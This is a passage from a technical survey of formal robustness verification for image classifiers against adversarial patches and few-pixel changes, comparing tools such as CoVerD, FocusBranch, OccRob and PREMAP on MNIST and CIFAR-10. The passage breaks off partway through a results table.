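If all these margins are positive, the image is certified. Chiang and colleagues also put the margins into the training loss, as in certified training against l-infinity attacks. For a 2 by 2 patch on CIFAR-10, this takes 961 interval passes for every training image.

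Most of those passes contribute nothing to the loss. Each rival class has one worst position, so with ten classes at most nine positions matter, but they are not known in advance. Chiang and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One picks a few positions at random. The other, guided training, uses a second network to predict the margins at all positions and then picks one position per class, favouring those with low predicted margins. Neither shortcut weakens the final proofs, because certification still checks every position.

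On CIFAR-10 with 2 by 2 patches, training on all positions gave an average certified accuracy of 39.9% and took 56 GPU-hours. Ten random positions gave 35.6% in under an hour, and ten guided positions gave 36.0% in just under four hours. The gaps were wider for 5 by 5 patches on MNIST. Training on all positions gave 60.4% there, guided training 53.1%, ten random positions 49.6%, and a single random position 24.1%.

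The time saved could be used to train a larger network. Training a wide five-layer network on all positions would have taken about 15 days. Training it on 20 guided positions took 22 hours, and the network reached 51.9% on CIFAR-10 with 2 by 2 patches. This is 12 points higher than the average for the smaller networks trained on all positions.

The next table shows how certified accuracy falls as the patch grows. Each network was the largest that Chiang and colleagues trained for its dataset and patch size.

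| Patch | MNIST positions | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 positions | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 729 | 91.6% | 961 | 50.8% |
| 4 × 4 | 625 | 69.4% | 841 | 36.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 576 | 59.7% | 784 | 30.3% |

Certified accuracy is lower for larger patches because the boxes are larger, which loosens the bounds and gives a real attacker more pixels to change. The number of queries is not the cause, since a larger patch has fewer positions. Training against larger boxes also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to only 47.8% for the CIFAR-10 network for 5 by 5 patches.

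Chiang and colleagues also ran the verification for other shapes with the same number of pixels, without retraining. A line of 25 pixels does not fit inside a 5 by 5 square, so the proofs for squares do not cover it. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against such lines was 29.0%, almost as high as for squares. On MNIST it was 32.4%, compared with 59.7% for squares, perhaps because a long line can cross or look like the stroke of a digit.

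They considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet in its existing form. A 42 by 42 patch on a 224 by 224 image has 33,489 positions, and interval arithmetic gives useful bounds only on networks trained for it. (Defences that mask parts of the image and compare the resulting labels avoid bounding the network, but they change how the classifier works.)

### Larger windows, fewer queries

A proof for a region also covers every patch inside it. On an MNIST digit, a 4 by 4 window contains nine positions of a 2 by 2 patch. Nine rows of nine such windows, placed every 3 pixels, contain all 729 positions, so 81 proofs are enough.

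More generally, suppose the patch is w by w, the image is n by n, and the windows start s pixels apart. To contain every patch, each window must have side w + s − 1. The number of windows is

⌈(n − w + 1)/s⌉²

where the brackets mean rounding up. The counts are the same for a 2 by 2 patch on a digit and a 6 by 6 patch on a 32 by 32 traffic sign, because both have 27 positions in each direction.

| Spacing s | Windows | Digit: window and free values | Sign: window and free values |
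|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 729 | 2 × 2, 4 | 6 × 6, 108 |
| 2 | 196 | 3 × 3, 9 | 7 × 7, 147 |
| 3 | 81 | 4 × 4, 16 | 8 × 8, 192 |
| 5 | 36 | 6 × 6, 36 | 10 × 10, 300 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 × 10, 100 | 14 × 14, 588 |

Using fewer queries makes each one harder because more pixels are free. The relative increase is smaller for large patches. Going from 729 queries to 81 quadruples the number of free values on the digit and nearly doubles it on the sign, although the sign's query is much harder to begin with.

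If the verifier cannot prove a window, nothing follows for the patches inside it. Even an attack on the window may not count, since it could change pixels in opposite corners, which no single 2 by 2 patch can do. The verifier then has to check the nine positions separately. If a window query takes c times as long as a patch query and succeeds with probability p, the average time per window, measured in patch queries, is

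c + 9(1 − p).

Checking the nine patches directly takes nine patch queries, so windows save time when p is greater than c/9. If half the window queries succeed and each takes no longer than a patch query, the verifier runs about 446 queries instead of 729.

A verifier can also merge positions later in the network. Take a first-layer neuron with weights of size 1/28, as in the earlier example. A 2 by 2 patch gives the neuron's input a range 4/28, or 0.14, wide, while a 4 by 4 window gives it a range 0.57 wide. If the verifier instead computes a range for each of the nine patch positions in the window, then takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, the merged range is at most 0.29 wide. It is narrower than the window's range because each of the nine ranges allows only four pixels to change at once.

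Chiang and colleagues also tested this idea, which they call bound pooling, as a way to shorten training. Merging blocks of 16 neighbouring positions after the first layer cut the training time for 2 by 2 patches on MNIST from 20.1 to 13.2 hours, while certified accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.9%. With 5 by 5 patches, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 38.3%. Sampling positions gave a better trade-off between training time and accuracy, but the final proof can't use sampling because it must cover every position, although it may merge them.

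### Covering designs for few-pixel attacks

The same idea becomes essential when the attacker may change any t pixels anywhere in the image. An MNIST digit has 15.6 billion sets of four pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five, so running one query per set is infeasible. A verifier can instead prove that the classifier is robust when all the pixels in a larger set may change, which also proves robustness for every subset of those pixels.

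To leave no gaps, the larger sets must contain every possible set of t pixels. A collection with this property is called a covering design, and its sets are called blocks. A small example has seven pixels and seven blocks of three:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Every one of the 21 possible pairs lies in one of these blocks, so seven proofs cover all attacks on two pixels.

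Calzone, a verifier from Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), applies this to images. It chooses block sizes by testing sample blocks of different sizes to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes. If a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and tries to verify those. If a failing block has only t pixels, Calzone passes it to a mixed-integer solver, which either proves the block safe or finds an attack.

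*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes CoVerD, a successor to Calzone that allows blocks of different sizes and constructs them as it goes to avoid storing them all. In one example, 292,561 blocks replaced the 15.6 billion sets of four pixels. Proofs succeeded for 94% of blocks with 34 pixels but only 66% of blocks with 41, so the larger blocks would have left many more failed blocks to refine. CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

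Both tools prove more than they need to because they let all 34 pixels of a block change at once, although the attacker can change only four. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) enforces the t-pixel limit within each block, which gives tighter bounds.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), the newest tool in this line, can also fix some of the changed pixels and leave the others free to be anywhere in the image. With five changed pixels, for example, it can split the problem into 784 cases, each of which fixes a different pixel and lets the other four be anywhere. To bound a linear function of the image, the program adds up the largest effects that the permitted number of pixels can have, so it doesn't have to list the possible sets of pixels. If a case fails, the program fixes a second pixel, and so on. It tests samples first to decide whether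 to start this way or with a covering design.

Deng and colleagues compared the tools on networks for MNIST digits and clothing images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They excluded images with a known five-pixel attack, which left 740 cases. FocusBranch proved 641 of these, the convex-hull version of CoVerD 375, and the original CoVerD 100. Part of FocusBranch's gain comes from processing cases in batches on a GPU, which the convex-hull version cannot do.

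These results also apply to small patches. A 2 by 2 patch has four pixels, so a proof against changes to any four pixels covers all 729 patch positions. FocusBranch proved 98.8% of its four-pixel cases, on networks with up to about 4,500 neurons. These proofs took more effort than a patch proof requires, since they also ruled out attacks on billions of four-pixel sets that no patch could form.

This approach fails for larger patches because the stronger claim is usually false. A 6 by 6 patch has 36 pixels, but on one of Deng and colleagues' MNIST networks, attackers who could choose any six pixels already succeeded on 54 of 100 digits. Across all the networks, FocusBranch proved only 57% of the remaining six-pixel cases. Overlapping blocks also cause some repeated work, which Deng and colleagues list as a limitation of the tool.

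Covering designs could be more useful against several patches. With two 2 by 2 patches on a digit, each patch lies in one of the 81 windows described above. Freeing two windows at a time takes 3,240 queries instead of 265,356, with 32 free pixels in each. A covering design reduces the number further by arranging the 81 windows in 90 groups of nine so that every pair of windows shares a group. Then 90 queries would cover every pair of patches, but each would free 144 of the 784 pixels, and many would probably fail. Groups of three windows would free only 48 pixels at a time and take 1,080 queries.

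### Sharing proofs between positions

The 729 queries for one digit repeat much of the same work because they all start from the same image. Fischer and colleagues reduce this repetition with proof sharing. The verifier chooses a region of values at an intermediate layer and proves once that every point in it leads to the correct label. If a later query's values at that layer all fall inside the region, the verifier can stop there because it has already proved the rest.

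They call such a region a template. To make one, they look for the largest l-infinity ball around the image that the verifier can prove safe. They compute the range of each neuron at the chosen layer over this ball, which gives a box. The box may contain points that the ball never reaches, so they scale it to the largest size that the verifier can still prove safe through the remaining layers. Checking whether a query fits in the box takes two comparisons per neuron. If it does not fit, the verifier continues through the network as usual, so sharing never loses a proof.

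An l-infinity ball helps with patches even though a patch can turn a black pixel white and the ball cannot. At a neuron that sums all 784 pixels with weights of size 1/28, a ball with ε = 0.1 can shift the input by up to 2.8 in either direction, while a 2 by 2 patch can shift it by at most 0.14. The patch's range therefore usually lies well inside the ball's. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, Fischer and colleagues found that 61% of sampled patches fitted inside the ball's ranges at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

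Convolutional layers are less suitable for sharing. If a neuron sums nine pixels with weights of size 1/3, a 2 by 2 patch inside its window produces a range 1.33 wide. The ball's range is at most 0.6 wide, so it cannot contain the patch's range. Fischer and colleagues expect sharing to be difficult in convolutional networks until later layers combine information from across the image, by which point sharing saves less work.

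Das and colleagues express this trade-off in a formula. Suppose a network has L layers, each taking time ν to process, and the verifier has r queries and m templates at layer k. Making a template takes λ times as long as a full query, comparing a query with one template takes time η, and a share ρ of the queries fits a template. The speed-up is then

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

The second and third terms in the denominator are the overhead of making and checking templates, and the last is the work saved. If no query fits a template, ρ is zero and sharing only slows verification down. Placing templates at an early layer leaves more work to skip, but fewer queries fit there.

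On Fischer and colleagues' seven-layer MNIST network, 85.6% of the patch queries fitted a template at layer 2. If there were no overhead, the formula would give a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.856 × 5/7), or about 2.6, but the measured speed-up was 1.83. At layer 4, the speed-up could not exceed 1.75 even if every query fitted a template, and the measured value was 1.49. Every position still needs its own pass through the first k layers, so the time grows with the number of positions unless the verifier treats position as a variable.

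The best arrangement used one template at layer 2 and another at layer 3, both from the same ball. This cut the time per digit from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Dividing the image into quarters and making a template for each raised the share of queries that fitted from 94.1% to 95.0%, but increased the time to 3.49 seconds, longer than with no sharing. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, sharing made verification against 2 by 2 patches 1.2 to 2 times as fast. All these networks had fully connected layers and interval training against patches, which favours the method.

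Das and colleagues tested how well fixed templates at layers 2 and 3 work on a wider range of networks. Where few queries fitted, the templates slowed verification by up to 14%. Their own tool, FastCert, first runs a sample of 200 queries for each image and estimates ρ at different layers with one, two or four templates. It uses a layer only if

ρ ≥ (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k),

which is the condition for S to be at least 1. If no layer qualifies, FastCert does without templates.

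On one adversarially trained MNIST network, only 0.5% of queries fitted the fixed templates, and verification ran at 0.91 times its speed without templates. FastCert found templates that fitted 88.7% of the queries and raised this to 1.17 times. Over 48 combinations of network, query set and bounding method, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed templates, and at best 2.10 times as fast as verification without templates. When sharing could not help, FastCert's sampling slowed verification by 1.6% on average, compared with 10.1% for fixed templates. On the convolutional networks, FastCert gained at most 8%.

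All these timings are for few-pixel queries that Calzone and CoVerD generated, with up to 75,000 queries per image. Das and colleagues report on 2 by 2 patches in an appendix, which anyone who wants to use the method on patches should read. It charts how many neurons stay stable across positions and how many queries fit a template at each layer, but gives no running times. The charts show that stable neurons do not guarantee a fit: in CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or adversarial training, many early neurons stayed stable across positions, yet few queries fitted. (Das and colleagues count 1,024 patch queries for a CIFAR-10 image, although a 2 by 2 patch has only 961 positions that lie fully inside it.)

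The speed-up for patches could be larger or smaller than for blocks from a covering design. A patch frees only four pixels, whereas a block may free 100 or more, so patch queries should fit a template more easily. But a digit has only 729 patch queries, so the time taken to make each template is spread over about a hundredth as many queries. A sample of 200 would be 27% of the patch queries, compared with 0.3% of 75,000 block queries. FastCert would probably need a much smaller sample to be worth using on patches.

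## Searching all patch positions in one query

Even with shared proofs, a verifier has to start a separate query for each patch position. Linear bounds offer a way around this, because the position matters only in the last step of the calculation. Bound propagation ends with a weighted sum of the pixels that the margin never falls below:

m(x) ≥ c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker can set pixel i, whose original value is aᵢ, to anything between 0 and 1. The largest effect this can have on the sum is

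dᵢ = min(cᵢ(1 − aᵢ), −cᵢaᵢ),

which is zero or negative. Each pixel contributes independently, so a patch lowers the sum by at most the total of dᵢ over the pixels it covers. The verifier can compute every dᵢ once, slide a window across the image and keep the lowest total. In a colour image, dᵢ includes the effects of all three channels.

For example, suppose a 3 by 3 grey image has a margin bound of 0.75 before any attack, and these values of dᵢ:

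0, −0.1, −0.2

−0.1, −0.3, −0.1

0, −0.2, 0

A 2 by 2 patch has four positions in this 3 by 3 image, with totals of −0.5, −0.7, −0.6 and −0.6. The worst total, −0.7, leaves a margin of 0.05, which proves robustness at all four positions. Freeing all nine pixels would lower the bound by 1.0, making it negative, so it would prove nothing. For a 28 by 28 digit, a program that keeps running totals can compare all 729 positions with a few thousand additions, whereas separate queries would need 729 passes through the network.

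### What a single query loses

The weighted sum has to be a valid bound at every position, which makes it looser than a bound for one position. The lines that replace each ReLU depend on the neuron's range, and that range must now allow for a patch anywhere in the image.

A simple network shows how much this can matter. Each of its n pixels feeds its own neuron, hᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − 0.5), and the rival class's score is the sum of the neurons' outputs. Every pixel starts at 0.5 and the attacker can change only one, so the rival's score can be at most 0.5. A query for one position finds exactly this maximum, because all the other neurons stay at zero.

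A query that covers all positions must let every neuron's input z range from −0.5 to 0.5, with an upper line of z/2 + 0.25. This line adds 0.25 for each neuron, even if the attacker never touches its pixel. For n pixels, the bound on the rival's score becomes 0.25(n + 1), which is 0.75 for two pixels and 196.25 for 784. Freeing all 784 pixels would give 392, so summing over positions only about halves the bound, which is still far too high.

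Real networks are less extreme, but convolutional layers have the same problem. A 5 by 5 patch on a digit image overlaps at most 49 of the 676 positions of a 3 by 3 filter, but a single query has to treat all 676 as possibly affected. One compromise is to divide the patch positions into regions and run one query per region. With four equal regions, the bound in the example falls from 196.25 to 49.25.

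### The convex hull of few-pixel attacks

If the attacker may change any t pixels instead of a patch, the verifier adds up the t lowest values of dᵢ. In the 3 by 3 example, the four lowest add up to −0.8, slightly lower than the sum for the worst patch. Chiang and colleagues had already used such sums for grey images. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) extends them to colour images and other pixel ranges, and identifies the convex set they correspond to.

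The images that an attacker can reach by changing t pixels do not form a convex set. For example, when t = 1, averaging two images that each have a different pixel changed gives an image with two changed pixels. The convex hull of these images is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe it by measuring how far each pixel has moved, as a fraction of the distance to its limit in that direction. The hull consists of all valid images whose fractions add up to at most t.

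A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The sum of the t lowest contributions is therefore the exact minimum over both, and no convex description of the attack could give a tighter bound. The same is true for patches, where the minimum is the lowest window total.

In one of their examples, three inputs can each range from −1 to 1, their original values are (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and an attacker may change any two of them. A neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is originally 3.95. Changing the first, second and third inputs can lower this value by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Letting all three inputs change gives a lower bound of −12, while subtracting only the two largest reductions gives −10.6. If the verifier enforces the limit of two changes but not each input's valid range, it can count the third input's reduction twice, and the bound drops to −19.15. In the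 small network that contains this neuron, only the bound of −10.6 leads to a proof that the output stays positive.

Volume is a poor guide to how useful a relaxation is. The set without the valid ranges has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many inputs, but it gives much worse bounds. For t above 4, it even proved fewer cases than letting every pixel in the tested blocks vary freely.

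A bound over the whole image was often too loose even for one changed pixel. On a fully connected MNIST network, it verified 94 of the 97 images that were actually robust. On four convolutional MNIST networks, each robust on 93 to 95 images, it verified 57, 43, 36 and 0. It verified none on the networks for clothing images and CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with the problem with shared ranges described above.

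The bound is more useful inside CoVerD, where enforcing the limit of t changes within each block makes it possible to verify larger blocks, and therefore fewer of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested ten images on each of eight networks. On robust images, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as the old one, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

These figures exclude images on which the old version reached its five-hour limit in all three runs, so they probably understate the gain. On one network, the new version finished three such images in 73 to 127 minutes on average. On images that were not robust, it was sometimes slightly slower, but in those cases both versions finished within minutes.

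### Position as an input to the network

Another way to cover all positions is to make the position itself an input. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, add a few layers in front of the classifier that place the patch on the image. If a patch w pixels wide starts at column p, then

max(0, 1 − max(0, p − i) − max(0, i − p − w + 1))

is 1 for every column i that the patch covers and 0 for columns at least one pixel away. A second formula does the same for rows. The program adds the two results for each pixel, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 only where a covered row meets a covered column. The next layer changes the covered pixels and passes the others through.

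All these steps are weighted sums and ReLUs, so an ordinary verifier can handle the extended network. Guo and colleagues used Marabou. They also allow fractional patch positions, so a black patch halfway between two pixels halves the brightness of both. This is closer to how a camera would record a real sticker than a patch that always lines up with the pixels.

The experiments divided the range into regions instead of searching all positions in one query, because a verifier could run out of time even on networks with only tens of ReLUs. Each query had a 60-second limit. The tests used the first 30 images of MNIST and GTSRB and fully connected networks with 600 and 343 ReLUs. In the main experiment, the attacker could change each pixel in the patch by at most ε.

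With 5 by 5 patches and ε = 0.05, the MNIST network was robust on 25 of 30 digits, and the traffic-sign network on 12 of the 21 signs with reported results. With ε = 0.4, these numbers fell to 8 and 2. Proving an image robust took between two and six minutes on average. The traffic-sign proofs cover every patch position, but the network is small and the proofs exclude stickers that change a pixel from black to white.

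### Switches for groups of pixels

*OccRob* is a formal verification framework specialised for patch attacks, and it predates the 2026 method that Nakagawa and colleagues present as the first. Both treat the patch position as a variable. Nakagawa and colleagues' narrower claim, to be the first to model patches as sparse groups of pixels, is more plausible.

They give each of the m groups, normally the fixed 2 by 2 cells described earlier, a switch s_g that is 0 or 1. The attack set for an attacker who can change k groups is

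‖x_g − a_g‖₂ ≤ ε·s_g for every group g, with s₁ + … + s_m = k.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. A mixed-integer program could search these switches together with a switch for every unstable ReLU, but that soon becomes too slow. Nakagawa and colleagues replace the ReLU switches with a semidefinite relaxation and keep only the group switches. They then remove those too, in three alternative ways:

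- **Full-Group** lets every group change by up to ε at the same time.
- **L2** requires the change to the whole image to have a length of at most kε.
- **Group-Lasso** adds up the lengths of the changes in all the groups and limits the total to kε.

Each set contains every permitted attack, so all three relaxations are sound.

For a linear function with k = 1, a real attack can lower the output by at most ε times the largest w_g, where w_g is the Euclidean length of the function's coefficients in group g. Group-Lasso gives the same bound. L2 allows a drop of ε times the square root of the sum of all w_g², and Full-Group allows ε times the sum of all w_g. If the 196 cells of a digit all have equal w_g, L2 overestimates the largest possible drop by a factor of 14 and Full-Group by a factor of 196.

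### Why Group-Lasso loses so little

When an attack can change only one group, the Group-Lasso set is exactly the convex hull of the single-group attacks, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. For example, if ε = 0.1, a change of length 0.06 in one group and 0.04 in another has lengths that add up to ε. It is a weighted average of two single-group attacks, each of length 0.1, with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

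In general, let δ_g be the change in group g, and give each changed group the weight ‖δ_g‖/ε. Rescaling δ_g to length ε and leaving the rest of the image unchanged gives a permitted attack. The original change is the weighted average of these attacks, with the unaltered image given any weight needed to bring the total to 1. Every point in the Group-Lasso set is therefore a weighted average of permitted attacks. The set is also convex and contains every permitted attack, so it is their convex hull.

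The table gives the average increase in the computed upper bound on the rival's lead, compared with the program that keeps the group switches. The averages are over 50 digit images, reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, on a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons.

| Attack set | Increase at ε = 0.1 | Increase at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Group | 92.82% | 1.07% |
| L2 | 20.76% | 0.19% |
| Group-Lasso | 0.34% | 0.00% |

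In the semidefinite relaxation, the rival's highest possible lead is a concave function of the image, so an average of several attacks can give the rival a slightly larger lead than any one of them. Replacing the attacks by their hull allows these averages and can therefore create a gap. A linear function would leave no gap, and this function is nearly linear over very small changes, which explains why the gap disappears at ε = 0.0001.

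The limits on pixel values can widen the gap. With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. Under Group-Lasso, this rise uses half of the permitted change, so another group can use the other half. No average of valid attacks could produce both changes. Pixels that are exactly black or white do not cause this problem because they can move inwards by the full ε.

The 0.34% figure measures only the effect of removing the group switches. The program used for comparison already replaces the ReLUs with looser conditions, so its result may be well above the true worst case.

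When more than one group is attacked, Group-Lasso is no longer the hull. It limits the total change to kε but allows a single group to change by that full amount, which is the same error that produced −19.15 in the earlier example. The hull also limits each group's change to ε. Nakagawa and colleagues could obtain the hull by enforcing the Full-Group and Group-Lasso conditions together, and the problem would still be a semidefinite program without switches.

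The L2 set is also larger than necessary. Changes of length ε in k separate groups have a combined length of √k·ε, because the squares of their lengths add up. The radius could therefore be √k·ε instead of kε, which for k = 10 is about 3.2ε instead of 10ε. With the smaller radius, the proof that Group-Lasso is always at least as tight as L2 would fail for k above 1, because Group-Lasso would still allow a change of length kε in one group.

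In the reported comparison with k = 10 on an adversarially trained network, Group-Lasso verified 80% of images, Full-Group 70% and L2 66%. L2 might have done better with the right radius, and the combined conditions would have proved at least as much as Full-Group or Group-Lasso alone.

### One small program per group

Removing the switches made the calculation much faster on the 5 by 5 images. Each network in this test had two hidden layers of equal width.

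| Neurons per layer | With switches | Full-Group | L2 | Group-Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.64 s | 0.161 s | 0.032 s | 0.036 s |
| 10 | 22.95 s | 0.11 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| 15 | 77.88 s | 0.057 s | 0.055 s | 0.059 s |
| 20 | 115.84 s | 0.080 s | 0.074 s | 0.081 s |

This comparison omits an obvious alternative. When only one group can change, the verifier can solve one semidefinite program for each group and take the worst result. With the same neuron ranges, this method gives the same bound as the program with switches. Computing the ranges separately for each group could give a better bound.

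The grouping rule that Nakagawa and colleagues describe divides a 5 by 5 image into only five groups: four 2 by 2 cells and one group for the nine remaining pixels. Solving one program per group, at 0.081 seconds each, would take about 0.4 seconds on the largest network, compared with 115.84 seconds for the program with switches. Group-Lasso would then be about five times as fast as an exact search over groups, instead of more than a thousand times as fast.

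Full-size digits have 196 cells, but trying them all may still be practical. The semidefinite matrix needs one row for each pixel that can change, one for each neuron, and one more. If only four pixels can change, the verifier can treat the other 780 as constants. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and ten outputs, this reduces the matrix from 835 rows to 55. Nakagawa and colleagues solved a 56-row problem in 0.06 seconds, so 196 such problems would take about 12 seconds for each rival class. Checking all 729 positions of a freely placed 2 by 2 patch, including those that straddle two cells, would take about 44 seconds.

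The single large program could well be slower than the 196 small ones. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of rows, an 835-row program takes about 3,500 times as long as a 55-row one. On a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, however, fixing the other pixels only reduces the matrix from 1,095 rows to 315. The large program would then take about 42 times as long as a small one, so a single query would be faster than 196 separate ones. These rough estimates suggest that whether a single query is faster depends on the network.

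### Did the verifiers face the same attack?

Nakagawa and colleagues also compared their method with existing verifiers on MNIST. They used 100 test digits and two fully connected networks, the smaller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and the larger with three of 100. They trained each network once normally and once adversarially. The table gives the share of images verified when the attacker may change one group.

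| Method | Smaller, normal, ε = 0.02 | Smaller, adversarial, ε = 0.10 | Larger, normal, ε = 0.02 | Larger, adversarial, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Group | 83% | 70% | 59% | 21% |
| L2 | 86% | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| Group-Lasso | 86% | 91% | 69% | 69% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 80% | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 77% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | 79% | 47% | 84% | 4% |

Their headline result is the 91% for Group-Lasso on the smaller adversarially trained network, where the best existing verifier reached 70%. This is not a certified accuracy, because they count an image as verified if it is safe against one specified rival class instead of all nine. (The image size is also unclear. They give the networks 784 inputs, but describe extracting 256 pixel values from each solution, which would fit a 16 by 16 image.)

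Nakagawa and colleagues also seem to have tested the existing verifiers against a much larger set of attacks. They call these verifiers norm-based methods and follow the evaluation in *SoK* (2020), a survey and benchmark by Li, Xie and Li that tests ordinary verifiers against l-infinity attacks on every pixel. The worst images found by the mixed-integer solver also suggest a larger attack set, because the changes spread across the whole digit and its background, while a solver restricted to one group could have changed only four pixels.

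A mixed-integer solver is complete, so with enough time it can verify every image that any sound method can verify against the same attacks. Time limits could explain its 0% on the larger network, but they are a less likely explanation for its result on the smaller one, which has only 40 hidden neurons. The solver more likely found real l-infinity attacks on some of the images that Group-Lasso proved safe against a single group.

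At ε = 0.1, an l-infinity attack can change each of the 784 pixels by 0.1, for a total Euclidean length of 2.8. The one-group attack is limited to a length of 0.1. The lead of 91% over 70% may therefore mostly reflect the smaller attack set.

If this reading is right, CROWN's 84% on the larger, normally trained network is a stronger result than it appears, because the l-infinity ball contains every one-group attack with the same ε, so CROWN's proofs also cover the patches. In that case, CROWN verified at least 15 images that Group-Lasso could not, even though Group-Lasso had to rule out far fewer attacks. The description of the attack was nearly as tight as possible, so the semidefinite relaxation of the network itself must have been too loose.

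Nakagawa and colleagues argue that their method helps most on difficult images. For images that only Group-Lasso verified, the computed bound on the rival's lead averaged −1.69, compared with −10.94 for images that every method verified. But images with narrow margins are also the most likely to fail against a larger attack set, so these averages are consistent with both explanations.

A fairer test would run CROWN on the same groups one at a time. Each query would let four pixels change by up to ε, which slightly overestimates the permitted change. Fischer and colleagues measured 3 milliseconds per position for fast bound propagation on a larger MNIST network. At that speed, all 196 queries would take about 0.6 seconds.

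The single-query approach does not need the limit on Euclidean length. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's theorem for colour images treats the channels of a pixel as values that change together, and counts only the channel that has moved the largest fraction of its possible distance. A verifier could treat the four pixels of a cell as four channels in the same way, which would give the exact convex hull for cells with unrestricted content. For patches that can overlap, it could split the total change into one part for each position, which would add 2,916 variables for a 2 by 2 patch on a digit. Neither change would remove the looseness caused by using the same neuron ranges for every position.

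## Measuring how much of the attack set is safe

When a verifier finds an attack or runs out of time, its user learns little about how often the network fails. The attack may be a rare exception or one of billions, and an "undecided" result may mean that the proof was nearly finished or that it had no chance of finishing. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring how much of the attack set makes the network fail. Its example is a carmaker that has to decide whether its classifier is safe to put on the road, even though the classifier will almost certainly never be perfectly robust.

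The part of the attack set that the network labels correctly is the preimage of the correct label. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, which is generally harder than finding out whether one exists. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only four inputs and 21 hidden neurons, an exact method took 1.8 hours on average.

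Researchers compute an inner approximation, which is a collection of simpler regions that lie entirely within the preimage, the part of the attack set that the network labels correctly. Its coverage is its volume divided by the volume of the preimage. The guaranteed share of the attack set is the same volume divided by the volume of the whole attack set. If the network labels 80% of the attack set correctly and the inner approximation covers 75% of that part, the guaranteed share is 60%.

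### Building the inner approximation

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same linear bounds as ordinary verifiers. An ordinary verifier checks whether the bound on each margin is positive at the worst image, while PREMAP keeps every image where all the bounds are positive. A digit has nine rival labels, which give nine linear conditions. Together with the limits of the attack set, these conditions define a polytope (a region with flat sides) in which the network labels every image correctly.

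The two-neuron network from the section on l-infinity proofs can serve as an example again. Its inputs run from −1 to 1, and the rival scores

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the correct class now scores 1.5 instead of 2.5. The rival's score y reaches 2 at (1, 0), so the classifier is not robust, but y stays below 1.5 on 86% of the square. The linear bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2, which guarantees the correct label wherever x₁ is below −0.5. That region is a quarter of the square, so the bound covers 25/86, or 29%, of the safe area.

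The areas are easy to compute in two dimensions, but computing the volume of a polytope with hundreds of dimensions takes too long. PREMAP estimates the volume by drawing random images from the attack set and counting how many fall in the polytope and how many the network labels correctly. Of 10,000 random points in the example, about 2,500 would fall in the polytope and 8,600 in the preimage.

PREMAP also uses the sample to enlarge the polytope. Like α-CROWN, it can adjust the slopes of the lines that replace the ReLUs, but it does so to increase the polytope's volume instead of the worst-case margin. Gradient descent cannot directly maximize the number of sample points inside the polytope because that number changes in jumps, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth score that rises as points outside the polytope get closer to it.

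If the coverage is still too low, PREMAP splits the attack set on an unstable neuron and computes a new polytope for each side. In the example, it might split the sum neuron first. The two new polytopes together cover 62.5% of the square, which raises the coverage to 73%.

PREMAP next splits the region with the largest gap between the estimated volumes of the preimage and the polytope. The gap is about 5% of the square in the half where the sum neuron is off and about 19% in the other half, so PREMAP splits the other half on the difference neuron. This split fixes both ReLUs there, which makes the bound exact and raises the total coverage to 95%.

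The order of splitting matters much more in a real network. PREMAP splits the neuron that is on for closest to half of the random images. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches a target, such as 75% or 90%, or after a set number of splits. A user can also stop it earlier and keep the polytopes found so far.

(PREMAP can split input ranges instead, which works better for controllers with a few inputs. For a digit, it would have to try out 784 possible splits at every step, which can exceed the memory of a graphics card.)

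The boundary between a neuron's on and off states is a flat plane in the space of images for first-layer neurons, but it bends for later ones. To split on a later neuron, Zhang and colleagues replace the bent boundary with a flat one taken from a linear bound on the neuron's input. This keeps the polytopes from overlapping, but it can leave some images on the wrong side, where the bound computed for that side does not apply to them. A strict guarantee therefore has to include the neuron's actual state as a condition, which is how Björklund and colleagues define the regions in their successor program, PREMAP2.

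### Results on a digit

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on a fully connected MNIST network with 100 neurons per hidden layer, with a target of 75% coverage. The table compares two versions of the program, one of which adds β-CROWN's multipliers so that each split also tightens the bounds on the rest of the network. Each cell gives the coverage, the number of polytopes and the time.

| Attack set | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
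|---|---|---|
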